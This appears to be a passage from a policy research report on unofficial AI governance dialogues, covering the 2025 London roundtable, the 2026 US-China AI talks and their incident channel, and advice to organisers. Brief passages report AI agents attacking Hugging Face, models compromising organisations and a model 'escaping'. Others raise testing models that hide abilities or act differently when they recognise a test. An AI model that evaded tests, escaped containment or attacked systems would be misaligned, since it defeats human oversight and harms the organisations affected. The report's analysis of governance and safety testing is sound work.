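The seventh Athens Roundtable met in London on 4 December 2025. The Future Society organised it with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. About 140 people attended, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). After public panels in the morning, The Future Society held two closed sessions for groups it had selected. In one, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed what AI should never be allowed to do (The Future Society, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, 2026). In the other, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed how to prevent and respond to serious accidents (The Future Society, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, 2026). Both groups included people from leading AI companies and national AI safety institutes.

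The sessions followed the Chatham House Rule. The Future Society transcribed the discussions, anonymised the transcripts and analysed them using deliberAIde, an online platform. It published the results two months later.

Many closed dialogues publish nothing, or only a text that everyone has accepted, so outsiders do not learn what the participants argued about. The London reports give some of the arguments. In the session on accidents, some participants wanted companies to plan for plausible accidents before releasing a system, because some harms are irreversible. Others thought such rules would be burdensome and speculative, and that critics would label them "overreach". Most participants wanted countries to coordinate their rules, but some doubted that this would work, because countries differ in how much risk they will accept. Legislators who were not invited can weigh these reasons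 for themselves. A transcript also makes it harder for an organiser to leave out an awkward objection.

The procedure still depends on trusting the organiser. The Future Society published its analysis but not the transcripts, so outsiders cannot compare the two. It reports "strong consensus" on some points without giving numbers. Readers also cannot tell whether an objection to a new rule came from a company that would have to obey it or from a human rights lawyer. Globethics labels many of its quotations by role, which helps readers judge the speaker's motives but makes anonymity harder to protect, because a label such as "European Foreign Minister" fits few people.

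The Future Society also has a stake in the subject because it helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines three months before the meeting. Its report on the red lines session warns that the proposals "do not represent full consensus among participants". Yet it concludes that the areas they discussed "underscore growing global consensus", which a discussion among 76 invited people cannot show.

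Recording also has a drawback, because participants must trust whoever keeps the recording as well as the other people in the room. A Chinese scholar or an engineer at an AI company might reasonably say less as a result.

### Which professions belong in the room

In 2024, Xu and Sun complained that people from foreign policy and the military dominated the talks. They wanted Americans and Chinese from other professions to attend, rather than people from more countries. They suggested joint research on topics such as algorithmic bias and deepfakes, and expected academics to concentrate on technical problems instead of discussing existential risk in an alarmist way. Andrew Yao's warning in Shanghai a month later showed that this expectation was wrong for some of the most eminent scientists.

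*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, is more positive about the existing talks. It calls the Thailand meeting and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue "essential forums for candid, technical discussions". Xu and Sun's complaint is fairer on some subjects than on others. Retired officers are the right people to ask how a pilot's death might start a war, and the group in Thailand discussed weapons testing in detail. But few of them could explain how a language model might hide its abilities during a safety test.

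Companies that are invited to a dialogue may not send the engineers who design AI systems. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, surveyed and interviewed experts on AI governance. Sceptics said that companies usually send policy staff to informal talks instead. The 17 people who answered the general survey also rated companies lowest on qualities such as trustworthiness and willingness to share safety information, with an average of 2.54 out of 5. Academics scored highest, at 3.67. The sample is tiny, and Globethics was a partner in the project, so it is not an independent check on dialogues like Globethics' own. Still, the results suggest a problem for organisers, because the companies that other participants trust least employ the people who know most about advanced AI.

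### What more seats cost

A wider group usually covers more topics. The IDAIS scientists agreed on five red lines in Beijing, all concerning dangerous abilities or actions of AI systems. The experts in London discussed seven areas, including children's safety, weapons, and human rights and justice. One of their proposed red lines would forbid the use of AI to monitor or target people for their political beliefs. This ban makes the list easier to defend before a parliament or a human rights group, but it is hard to imagine the Chinese government accepting it. The participants still considered coordination between the United States and China a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control.

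Large meetings also give each person little time to speak. In a four-hour session, 76 people speaking in turn would have about three minutes each. The Future Society divided the participants into smaller groups, which gave everyone more time but meant that nobody heard the whole discussion. Even the small, stable Brookings and Tsinghua teams settled for two glossaries instead of one.

As more groups join a meeting, the people who build AI become a smaller share of it. Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* reports 180 participants at a broad gathering on AI governance that this human rights coalition helped convene. Of these, 70 came from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. Companies can learn a great deal about the effects of their products from such a meeting, but hardly anyone present may be able to change those products.

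Countries that do not build advanced AI still have some power over those that do. In a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe argued that these countries can pool their resources and use their markets and regulations to influence developers. A former minister at the Globethics forum gave a small example, asking why only Brazil had taken down a chatbot after reports that it sexually manipulated children.

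The choice between wide and narrow dialogues may therefore depend on the task. The experts Ebner and colleagues consulted thought countries could most easily cooperate on training officials, reporting incidents and agreeing on names for risks, and that sharing the details of advanced models or access to computing power was least feasible. Incident reporting works better with many countries taking part, since an accident may happen anywhere. A discussion of how to stop a particular model from deceiving its testers needs fewer people, with much more knowledge of the model.

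### Contact with officials, but no traceable effect

No public evidence shows that either the Globethics series or the London sessions changed what a government or the UN did, and no official has said publicly that they used the work. Both organisers did reach officials. Diplomats attended Globethics' dinner, and the speakers in London included Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, and an adviser from the European Commission's AI Office. Before its forum, Globethics promised in *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2025) that the results would feed into "a shared roadmap" for AI.

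Both meetings were official pre-events of India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025), a preview of the London meeting on the OECD's AI site, mentions this status, and Globethics advertised it as "a global milestone". IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, invited applications for pre-events from almost any kind of organisation and offered successful applicants co-branding and publicity. Northeast Herald's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 attracts over 35,000 registrations* counted more than 500 such events before the summit. Pre-event status shows that the summit's organisers approved of the meetings, but it doesn't show whether anyone read the results.

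If The Future Society and its partners influenced Guterres on red lines, their public campaign is a more likely explanation than the London meeting. Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency, when he addressed the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. Gill had spoken at the London meeting seven months earlier and could have carried the idea to him. But the campaign had already presented its call for red lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with far more publicity.

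Globethics' concerns also resemble the results of the UN meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists human rights, the protection of children and gaps between countries among the recurring themes. But delegations from 163 countries took part, and many of them would have raised these subjects without prompting from Globethics.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) and the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), at a law university in Delhi, sent written proposals to the UN before the Global Dialogue. CCG and GNI (2026) asked it to look beyond dangers such as nuclear and biological weapons, and to give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. They also wanted attention to the people who label data for AI companies. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports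 that the two organisations held a meeting in Geneva immediately after the Dialogue, where members heard from the Dialogue's co-chairs. These documents have dates and a known recipient, so a researcher can compare them with what the UN later wrote. Agreement would by itself be little evidence of influence, however, because the submission supported themes that the co-chairs had already proposed.

Some people in the regions that these dialogues hope to include doubt that informal talks work. In the survey by Ebner and colleagues, 44 per cent of the Latin American respondents rated the effectiveness of such talks at 1 or 2 out of 5, though the percentages suggest that only nine people answered. One interviewee was more positive, and said that the talks help officials "adjust details in regulation that we might not have considered otherwise". The study also discusses a proposed "duty to respond",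 under which official bodies would have to give formal feedback on what civil society groups send them. If governments accepted this duty, organisers would know whether officials had read their recommendations.

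## Unofficial talks around the 2026 Trump-Xi meetings

Paffenholz and Hashem found in Yemen and Syria that unofficial groups can do little for official talks that have stalled. Unofficial US-China dialogues on AI had that problem for more than two years, as the two governments held no official talks devoted to AI between the Geneva meeting of May 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that month, the governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Experts who take part in unofficial dialogues had publicly proposed such a channel months earlier, so 2026 is a good test of how much their proposals matter once governments are willing to talk.

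### From Beijing to Shenzhen

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model to the public. The Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this the turning point in the effort to restart official talks.

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, counted talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" and thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks. The talks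 actually started after four months. In July, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had still not issued a formal statement to match Beijing's.

On 20 September, a few days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

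When Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by the end of November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side. Neither government accepted any limit on what its companies could build, but the summit produced more than it first seemed to. On the day the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, that the summit had finished "without a formal AI agreement".

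The two governments gave the dialogue different names. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) summarised, used "AI". The difference could matter because "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human abilities, so an official could argue that a promise to report "super intelligence" incidents does not cover an ordinary model that breaks into a hospital's computers. The consultant Paul Triolo had expected the first meeting to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The Brookings and Tsinghua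 teams had spent years comparing definitions for much the same reason.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would let each side share how it tests advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Euronews summarized their differences in the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had nevertheless agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

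As of early December, neither government appears to have reported that the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What participants heard over the summer

While the governments were preparing, experts from the two countries met often. Samm Sacks, who had found a sense of shared vulnerability in these talks, told NPR that participants could discuss sensitive matters more candidly there. Jack Shanahan noticed that the Chinese participants still saw their country as the underdog, but for the first time he heard them argue that "AI is too important not to have these dialogues".

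Around the end of June, R. David Edelman and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University described their dialogue on stage at a UN conference in Geneva. Such publicity was unusual for a project that had begun with fourteen months of silence. Edelman told the Brookings podcast that Americans constantly complain that technology is moving faster than government, but that it was "a really important statement" when people in Beijing admitted the same. Chinese participants had also told the Americans that they worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

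In late August, the two sides discussed limits on AI at a track 1.5 meeting in Beijing. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who took part, mentioned it on social media, according to the Reuters report *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). It was probably the meeting that the Asia Society co-hosted with the Communist Party's International Department.

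These conversations continued while official relations were poor. Sarah Beran told NPR that each country feared the other would use AI "as a cudgel", which made AI one of the hardest subjects to discuss. Sacks thought the disagreements made it doubtful that track two was useful, and wanted the two governments to signal that they had to work together on AI safety. Scott Kennedy doubted that unofficial talks could make up for weak leadership, but thought they could at least give officials a "road map" of how each side might react.

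NPR published those comments on 18 September. Bessent announced his proposal two days later, and within a week the governments had agreed on a channel. Kennedy was too pessimistic about the leaders, but the episode supports his view of track two. The experts had been making similar proposals since May, but by September the two presidents were about to meet and their officials wanted something to announce. According to Chen, Chinese officials had repeatedly told American officials how important the AI talks were to them, and saw the talks as a major result of the summit.

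Many of the people who comment publicly on official talks also run or join unofficial ones. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes track-two dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. Beran was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several track-two dialogues on various subjects, and Kennedy's think tank runs others. They know the field well, but they have a reason to say that dialogue is useful. Their proposals have dates, which makes them easier to judge than their opinions.

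### What experts proposed and what officials did

Singer made his main proposal on the eve of the Beijing summit, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He recommended that the governments begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, much as carmakers crash-test cars before selling them. They could discuss, for example, how to organise a "red team", a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. But he argued that they should not reveal the prompts that draw sensitive data out of a model, or the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into one. He also opposed any deal in which the United States would relax its chip export controls in return for Chinese promises about safety.

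The Brookings commentary of 14 July was more cautious. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted a regular exchange of technical methods, with no bargaining. Each country would explain what it does about a short list of dangers, and neither would make its precautions depend on the other's. They also wanted technical experts to accompany senior officials, because mismatched delegations had spoiled the Geneva talks in 2024. Export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. These were their own views, and Brookings published them separately from the work of its dialogue with Tsinghua.

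In the collection that Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua published in June, Xiao called for better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety tests. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggested extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. On 3 September, Xiao (2026) proposed in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that agencies in each country start by naming emergency contacts for AI, which could later grow into a full crisis channel. She also asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

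| Proposal | Who made it, and when | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Communicate about AI incidents | Xiao, 12 May, June and 3 September; Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, 14 May | Bessent proposed a notification mechanism on 20 September, and both governments announced a channel on 25 and 26 September |
| Compare methods of testing models | Xiao, 12 May; Singer, 13 May; Cai, 14 May; MacCarthy and Schonander, 14 July | Bessent put it on the American agenda on 10 November |
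| Do not bargain over chip exports | Singer, 13 May; MacCarthy and Schonander, 14 July | The September talks left export controls out |
| Send technical experts with senior officials | MacCarthy and Schonander, 14 July | Public accounts of the September talks name only economic and trade officials |
| Avoid new restrictions before a dialogue | Xiao, 3 September | The United States tightened its chip rules on 16 November, three days before the presidents met |
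| Extend human control beyond nuclear weapons | Sun, June | Trump and Xi agreed on this in November, according to Bessent |

Officials took up the proposals that required little of them. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown because he thought it would help China catch up, so experts who suggested mutual limits were working against his policy. A hotline for warnings was compatible with it because it would not stop American companies from building anything. Xiao's request about restrictions would have constrained US chip policy, and Washington ignored it.

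Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chips were left out of the September talks. This does not show that Singer or Brookings persuaded anyone, since many American officials opposed a bargain over chips anyway. Even Chris McGuire, a former White House official who wants tighter export controls, thought these controls were compatible with cooperation on safety, as long as the two subjects stayed separate. Officials also did not closely follow the rest of the Brookings advice. Chen reported that Washington wanted to raise China's alleged copying of American models, a kind of dispute that MacCarthy and Schonander had hoped to keep out of the talks.

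The choice of negotiators also went against advice. The Asia Society's analysis described an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, with power held mostly by people who cannot test advanced models rather than by those who know how. It warned that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate the agencies involved. Holding the talks within the trade consultations gave them a powerful sponsor on each side but did not close that gap.

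Xiao used the phrase "expertise-authority gap" in September, about two months after the Asia Society did. She probably took it from the Asia Society or one of its authors, though she could have heard it at a meeting. Ideas evidently spread quickly among the experts who attend these dialogues, but it is much harder to show that an idea has reached a minister.

### Who thought of the incident channel?

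Xiao published her proposal for emergency contacts seventeen days before Bessent announced his, but the timing is weak evidence that she influenced him, because other people had suggested something similar. Cai had called for incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning in May. By July, Triolo had suggested a "crisis management mechanism" that would include red lines for cyberattacks and other dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this too ambitious, but they suggested that each side might promise to contact the other if something urgent happened between meetings. Sacks told Reuters in early September that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be a good start. IST already had a project on communication systems for preventing conflict, although its article on the summit appeared too late to have inspired Bessent.

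None of them needed to borrow the idea, because Washington and Moscow had set up crisis communications during the Cold War, and anyone worried about accidents between two nuclear powers would have known about them.

The AI incidents of that summer were another good reason to want a channel. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several more cases, including three organisations compromised by Anthropic's models and misbehaviour by Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Xiao mentions that a Chinese open-source model helped contain the attack on Hugging Face. After events like these, a Treasury official could have thought of a notification system without having read any work from Tsinghua.

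The wording is slight evidence of Xiao's influence. Bessent first proposed a "notification mechanism", which might mean only a duty to send a warning. The governments settled on a "communication channel", through which the other side can presumably ask questions. That is closer to Xiao's June essay, which recommended stronger "communication channels regarding major AI incidents". But these are ordinary diplomatic words, and Chinese negotiators could easily have chosen them without her help.

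If she had any influence, it was more likely on Beijing's answer than on Washington's proposal. China accepted within a week, so its officials had probably thought about the subject before Bessent raised it, perhaps after reading their own experts or after preparatory meetings with the Americans. Or the experts may have been following the government. Just before the May summit, the party's official newspaper, *People's Daily*, described AI safety as a challenge that China shared with the United States, so a scholar who then proposed cooperation took little risk.

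The experts may still help make the channel work, because its unresolved questions are the sort that a retired ambassador and a few computer scientists can work through in two days. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

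*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Sun had already recommended some of what was missing: designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, instead of negotiating a full list of what each must disclose. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of Carnegie wanted technical exchanges on how to test a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how to build a test environment it cannot escape.

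A well-designed channel can still fail, as in 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out to Lim and Kok that the new arrangement also lacked a role for private companies. This omission is serious because a company will often be the first to know that its model has escaped.

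### Craig Mundie, the go-between

The best evidence that an unofficial dialogue contributed to the 2026 talks concerns Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. Chen reported on 4 September that he had become an important go-between and was "sounding out Chinese counterparts on U.S. proposals" for the official dialogue. She described him as co-chair of the US-China track-two dialogue on AI, but there are several and she did not specify which.

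Mundie's work passes two of the four checks for influence, because he was at work before the official talks and Chen names him as the carrier. Official acknowledgement is weaker, because the information comes from one anonymous source and the White House would not comment on the talks. Chinese and American officials were also holding their own preparatory meetings, which could explain whatever he achieved. Nobody has said which proposals he tried out, whether his counterparts were officials, or whether the US government changed anything after hearing from him.

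Mundie's role resembles how Beran's colleagues used track-two meetings when they wanted to restart military talks. Beran described that case publicly under her own name, so it is the stronger evidence. Together, the two accounts suggest that American officials of both parties find unofficial contacts useful for testing their own ideas.

Mundie's Chinese counterparts would also have wanted to know how far he could speak for Bessent. An outsider who tests official proposals is closer to Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, than to a professor who speaks only for herself. Mundie's Microsoft career may have helped him gain a hearing, since the company's ties with Beijing were among the deepest of any foreign technology company, as Reuters had reported in August. The same ties could lead an American critic to ask whose interests he had in mind.

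### Human control over military AI

Bessent's announcement in November went further than the nuclear statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says Trump and Xi agreed that people should take part in "any military decisions" involving AI. Later in the same interview he speaks only of a "major military operation", which is much narrower. A drone that chooses and attacks a single truck might break the first rule but not the second.

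The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed by 2020 that people should exercise appropriate oversight or control over AI weapons, and Sun proposed extending the Lima principle a few months before Shenzhen. Both came early enough to have influenced the presidents. But Sun thought the scope of a wider principle needed more discussion, which "could begin in Track-2 dialogues". If Bessent's account is complete, the presidents announced the principle first and left its scope for later.

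No one has named anyone who took Sun's suggestion to either president. Bessent had already added human authority over important decisions to the American agenda on 10 November, and the Lima statement was an obvious precedent for both governments. The experts may have their best opportunity now, because someone will have to decide what "major" means.

### Suspicion in Washington

Official talks did not end American suspicion of contact with China. In its notices for June, the House Select Committee on China (2026) announced a hearing on Chinese economic espionage and influence on American states and cities. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said Beijing's professed wish for "constructive" relations and "win-win" outcomes was among the "promises the CCP will always break". The notices name no AI dialogue or participant, but readouts often use the terms he distrusts. China's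 commerce ministry used both in September when it described the trade consultations that included the AI talks.

The suspicion has some basis. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos after Anthropic decided not to release it, and Dario Amodei refused. The request was not improper, but a security official could reasonably expect similar ones at an unofficial meeting, where the recipient may have less experience refusing them.

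Former officials have replied that dialogue protects American security. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, called it a form of "self-preservation" at an Asia Society event in July. She argued that Americans learn from talks where Chinese AI is going and where it is weak, and that a country that shuts itself out cannot understand a weakness, "much less how to exploit it". Chow (2026) reported her remarks in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* for the South China Morning Post.

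Chu's argument should appeal to people who think like Moolenaar. It is less helpful to the Chinese scholars organisers want to invite, because it confirms Chinese security services' suspicion that Americans come to collect intelligence. Citing the mutual interest Edelman describes is a safer way to defend a dialogue in public, because both delegations can repeat that argument at home.

In November, Bessent gave his speech on the official dialogue at the gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported. This gave unofficial diplomacy some support, because it showed that a cabinet member was willing to appear before an organiser of unofficial talks. In 1964, by contrast, the White House had been afraid even to send Pugwash a greeting. The National Committee is long established and does much besides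 track two, so Bessent's appearance did not endorse any particular AI dialogue.

### What Chinese experts can say

Xiao wrote in September that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet had become "increasingly limited". She wanted meetings online or in third countries, where experts could disagree openly without "unintended political, regulatory, or reputational consequences" for themselves or their employers. She added that they should not have to worry that taking part would make future travel or academic exchanges harder.

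She did not say which government was causing these worries. A researcher who attended could face trouble from an American visa officer, a Chinese university or a company's lawyers. Her appeal is good evidence that participants are anxious, but it does not show that China tightened its rules on travel or speech in 2026.

In the same article, Xiao criticised her own government, writing that Beijing had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the official talks and had therefore let the United States shape much of the discussion. This is mild criticism, and she was urging Beijing to pursue its interests more effectively. Still, a scholar who could only repeat official positions would hardly have published it in English under her own name three weeks before Xi's visit to Washington.

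Cai stayed closer to the government's line. She welcomed exchanges on testing and incidents, but said China would not accept safety rules that the United States had defined alone. An American who heard this at a track-two meeting would have learned something about what Beijing was likely to refuse.

Official talks may make it easier for Chinese experts to join unofficial ones. Chan said at Brookings that the government dialogue mattered, even if it achieved little at first, because it gave people in China a "green light from the top". On 28 September, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that China was willing to talk to the United States through the official dialogue "and other channels", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He did not mention track two, but Chinese experts could cite his statement when they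 seek permission to attend such talks.

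## How organisers manage mandates, secrecy and criticism

Even when both governments tolerate a dialogue, its organiser has to decide whose names to publish, what to keep off the agenda and how to answer a hostile senator. Three publications offer advice. Guest and colleagues wrote a guide for organisers in 2023. Their institute, IAPS, followed in May 2024 with a brief on what Americans and Chinese can discuss without leaking sensitive information. Christian Ruhl's report for Founders Pledge lists safeguards.

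The guide's writers drew on Pugwash, Asilomar and the workshops on AI ethics, which they chose without a systematic search, as well as two handbooks on track two and their own judgement. They acknowledge that the handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country, and that they themselves had limited experience of AI safety dialogues. They tell organisers to ignore a recommendation if the reasons for it do not apply.

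Nobody appears to have tested this advice by comparing dialogues that followed it with dialogues that did not. IDAIS is the nearest thing to a trial, because Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the guide, went on to run it. IDAIS has held five meetings while publishing its signatories' names, although the guide left open whether to do this. It might have done just as well if it had kept the names secret.

### Speaking for nobody else

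A personal-capacity rule is easy to apply. The chair announces that all participants represent only themselves, and repeats this if the conversation drifts towards promises. Guest and colleagues also advise making clear how little influence some participants have. An organiser could do this by asking each person to explain at the start which decisions they can make, which they can only advise on, and which they have no say in. Some will find this embarrassing, and a Chinese scholar may not want to specify who reads his reports, but brief discomfort is better than a broken promise that nobody had the authority to make.

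The guide recommends making the meeting feel like joint research instead of bargaining. It suggests that facilitators ask open questions, restate a view before answering it, and have participants identify shared goals early. Technical problems suit this approach because they more often have a right answer. If the whole group is stuck, a few participants with something in common can work on the problem separately. Peter Jones, who wrote one of the handbooks, gives the example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, whose shared experience might help them past a deadlock in a larger group. Jones once broke a deadlock by pointing out that each side thought its own politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each was waiting for the other to act first.

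People who avoid bargaining may also avoid the questions that divide their governments. Guest and his co-authors advise against spending much time on military AI, because talk of national security encourages people to think about winning. Their advice is for technical experts who meet to discuss accidents. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have discussed military AI over fourteen rounds, so the advice does not hold for every dialogue.

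Unofficial talks can also interfere with official ones. For example, an American professor might tell Chinese participants that Washington would surely accept a three-day deadline for reporting AI incidents, while American negotiators are still insisting on one day. Founders Pledge therefore advises organisers to keep the relevant governments informed.

A government that knows about a dialogue can also use it. A former American policymaker who worked at the Defense Department in 2020 told Ruhl that parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that year that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. According to this source, Chinese officials were so worried that they "sent signals" through track-two and track 1.5 dialogues with American institutions. The warning reached the department's leaders, who told their Chinese counterparts that no attack was coming. This is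 the best evidence in Founders Pledge's report that unofficial dialogues can carry messages in a crisis, because the person describing it was on the receiving side. But the source is anonymous, and American intelligence agencies may have learned of the fear independently.

Regular contact with officials raises the autonomy dilemma again, since a government that receives briefings may start to suggest what participants should say. An organiser can limit this by telling both governments the same things at the same time and asking neither to approve the agenda. This is harder on the Chinese side, where participants may need permission to attend.

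### The Logan Act

Americans who take part in unofficial diplomacy are sometimes accused of breaking the law. The Logan Act bans unauthorised dealings with foreign governments and their officers or agents, but only by citizens who intend to influence a foreign government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to "defeat the measures of the United States". People may still ask a foreign government for redress if it has injured them.

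Read literally, this could cover much of track two. A Tsinghua professor may or may not count as an agent of the Chinese government, but a serving official at a track 1.5 meeting is plainly an officer of it. An American who urges that official to retaliate against US chip controls is trying to influence China's conduct in a dispute. Explaining how to test a model for dangerous abilities is much less likely to be covered.

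According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018), prosecutors had brought only two indictments under the act since 1799. In 1803 a grand jury indicted a Kentucky farmer, Francis Flournoy, for a newspaper article in favour of a separate western nation allied to France. In 1853 the authorities arrested Jonas Levy for writing to the president of Mexico. Neither case led to a conviction. The State Department has occasionally enforced the act's prohibitions by suspending passports or restricting travel.

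A prosecution under the Logan Act today would also face constitutional objections. The act punishes speech because of its content, which American courts rarely allow, and a federal court remarked in 1964 that the words "defeat" and "measures" were too vague. That court did not have to rule on the act's validity, which remains undecided. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a somewhat similar law against helping foreign terrorist organisations, but Congress had supported that law with detailed findings, which the Logan Act lacks.

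The greater danger is political. In a 2022 letter, Richard Durbin, then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, described claims by Geoffrey Berman, formerly the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Berman said that in May 2018, after President Trump had attacked former Secretary of State John Kerry on Twitter for two days, the Justice Department told his office to investigate Kerry under the act. His office and prosecutors in Maryland both declined to bring charges, but few professors could afford the lawyers for two investigations or face them as calmly as a former secretary of state.

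Prosecutors do use a related law on foreign agents. Anyone, apart from diplomats and a few others, who acts in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general faces up to ten years in prison. Pickard reports in *Foreign Agent Crackdown Continues* that in May 2026 a jury convicted Lu Jianwang, a New Yorker whom prosecutors accused of running an unofficial Chinese police station. Attending a dialogue is very different, but a participant who agreed to carry out tasks for Chinese officials after returning home would have more to fear from this law than from the Logan Act.

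Ruhl advises organisers to be very clear that they are unofficial and to keep their own government informed. Doing so makes it harder for anyone to claim later that the participants hid their activities from the government, though it does not give them official authority.

### Suspicion of bias

Cyrus Eaton's money made Pugwash look pro-Soviet to many Americans, and organisers have been wary of funders with known opinions ever since. Guest and colleagues want non-partisan funders. Ruhl would ideally take money from neutral countries with no stake in the outcome, or from several funders at once so that no single one seems to be in charge, but such money is scarce. The Brookings dialogue relied on an American think tank and a mining magnate's charity from Australia, an American ally.

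Foreign funders can also make Chinese officials suspect an influence operation. To reduce this suspicion, Ruhl suggests that organisers present a danger as a question: "we think this problem is important; what do you think?" This works only if the organisers are willing to hear that the problem is not important.

A delegation of people who all favour cooperation is easy to dismiss. The guide therefore recommends including a range of views about the rival country. Ruhl, who thinks some dialogues lean slightly to the left, wants more American conservatives, and points out that Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate. A hawk who reports that the meeting was useful will also persuade people whom a dove could not. But a hawk might spend the meeting trying to win arguments. Organisers need hawks who will listen, and few of them may be willing to attend. A balanced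 delegation also does little to reassure the public if the organiser keeps the guest list secret.

Including experts from third countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China. These experts also bring their own knowledge, and some outsiders distrust any forum that only great powers attend. But larger groups find it harder to agree, and the most obvious invitees could make the balance worse. Guest and his co-authors observe that of the ten countries that produced the most AI research, only India was neither the United States, nor China, nor a clear American ally. A Chinese participant may reasonably feel outnumbered if the third-country experts are British, Canadian and Japanese. Inviting more people from neutral countries or from China's partners would correct this, but might reduce the group's expertise.

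The Brookings dialogue has continued through several meetings in Munich, which suggests that a neutral venue matters less than the handbooks imply. Visas and flight connections may be just as important. Ruhl thinks good hotels and business-class flights can be worth the money because they attract senior people and help them relax, but critics can also use such spending against the organisers.

### Names, readouts and reporters

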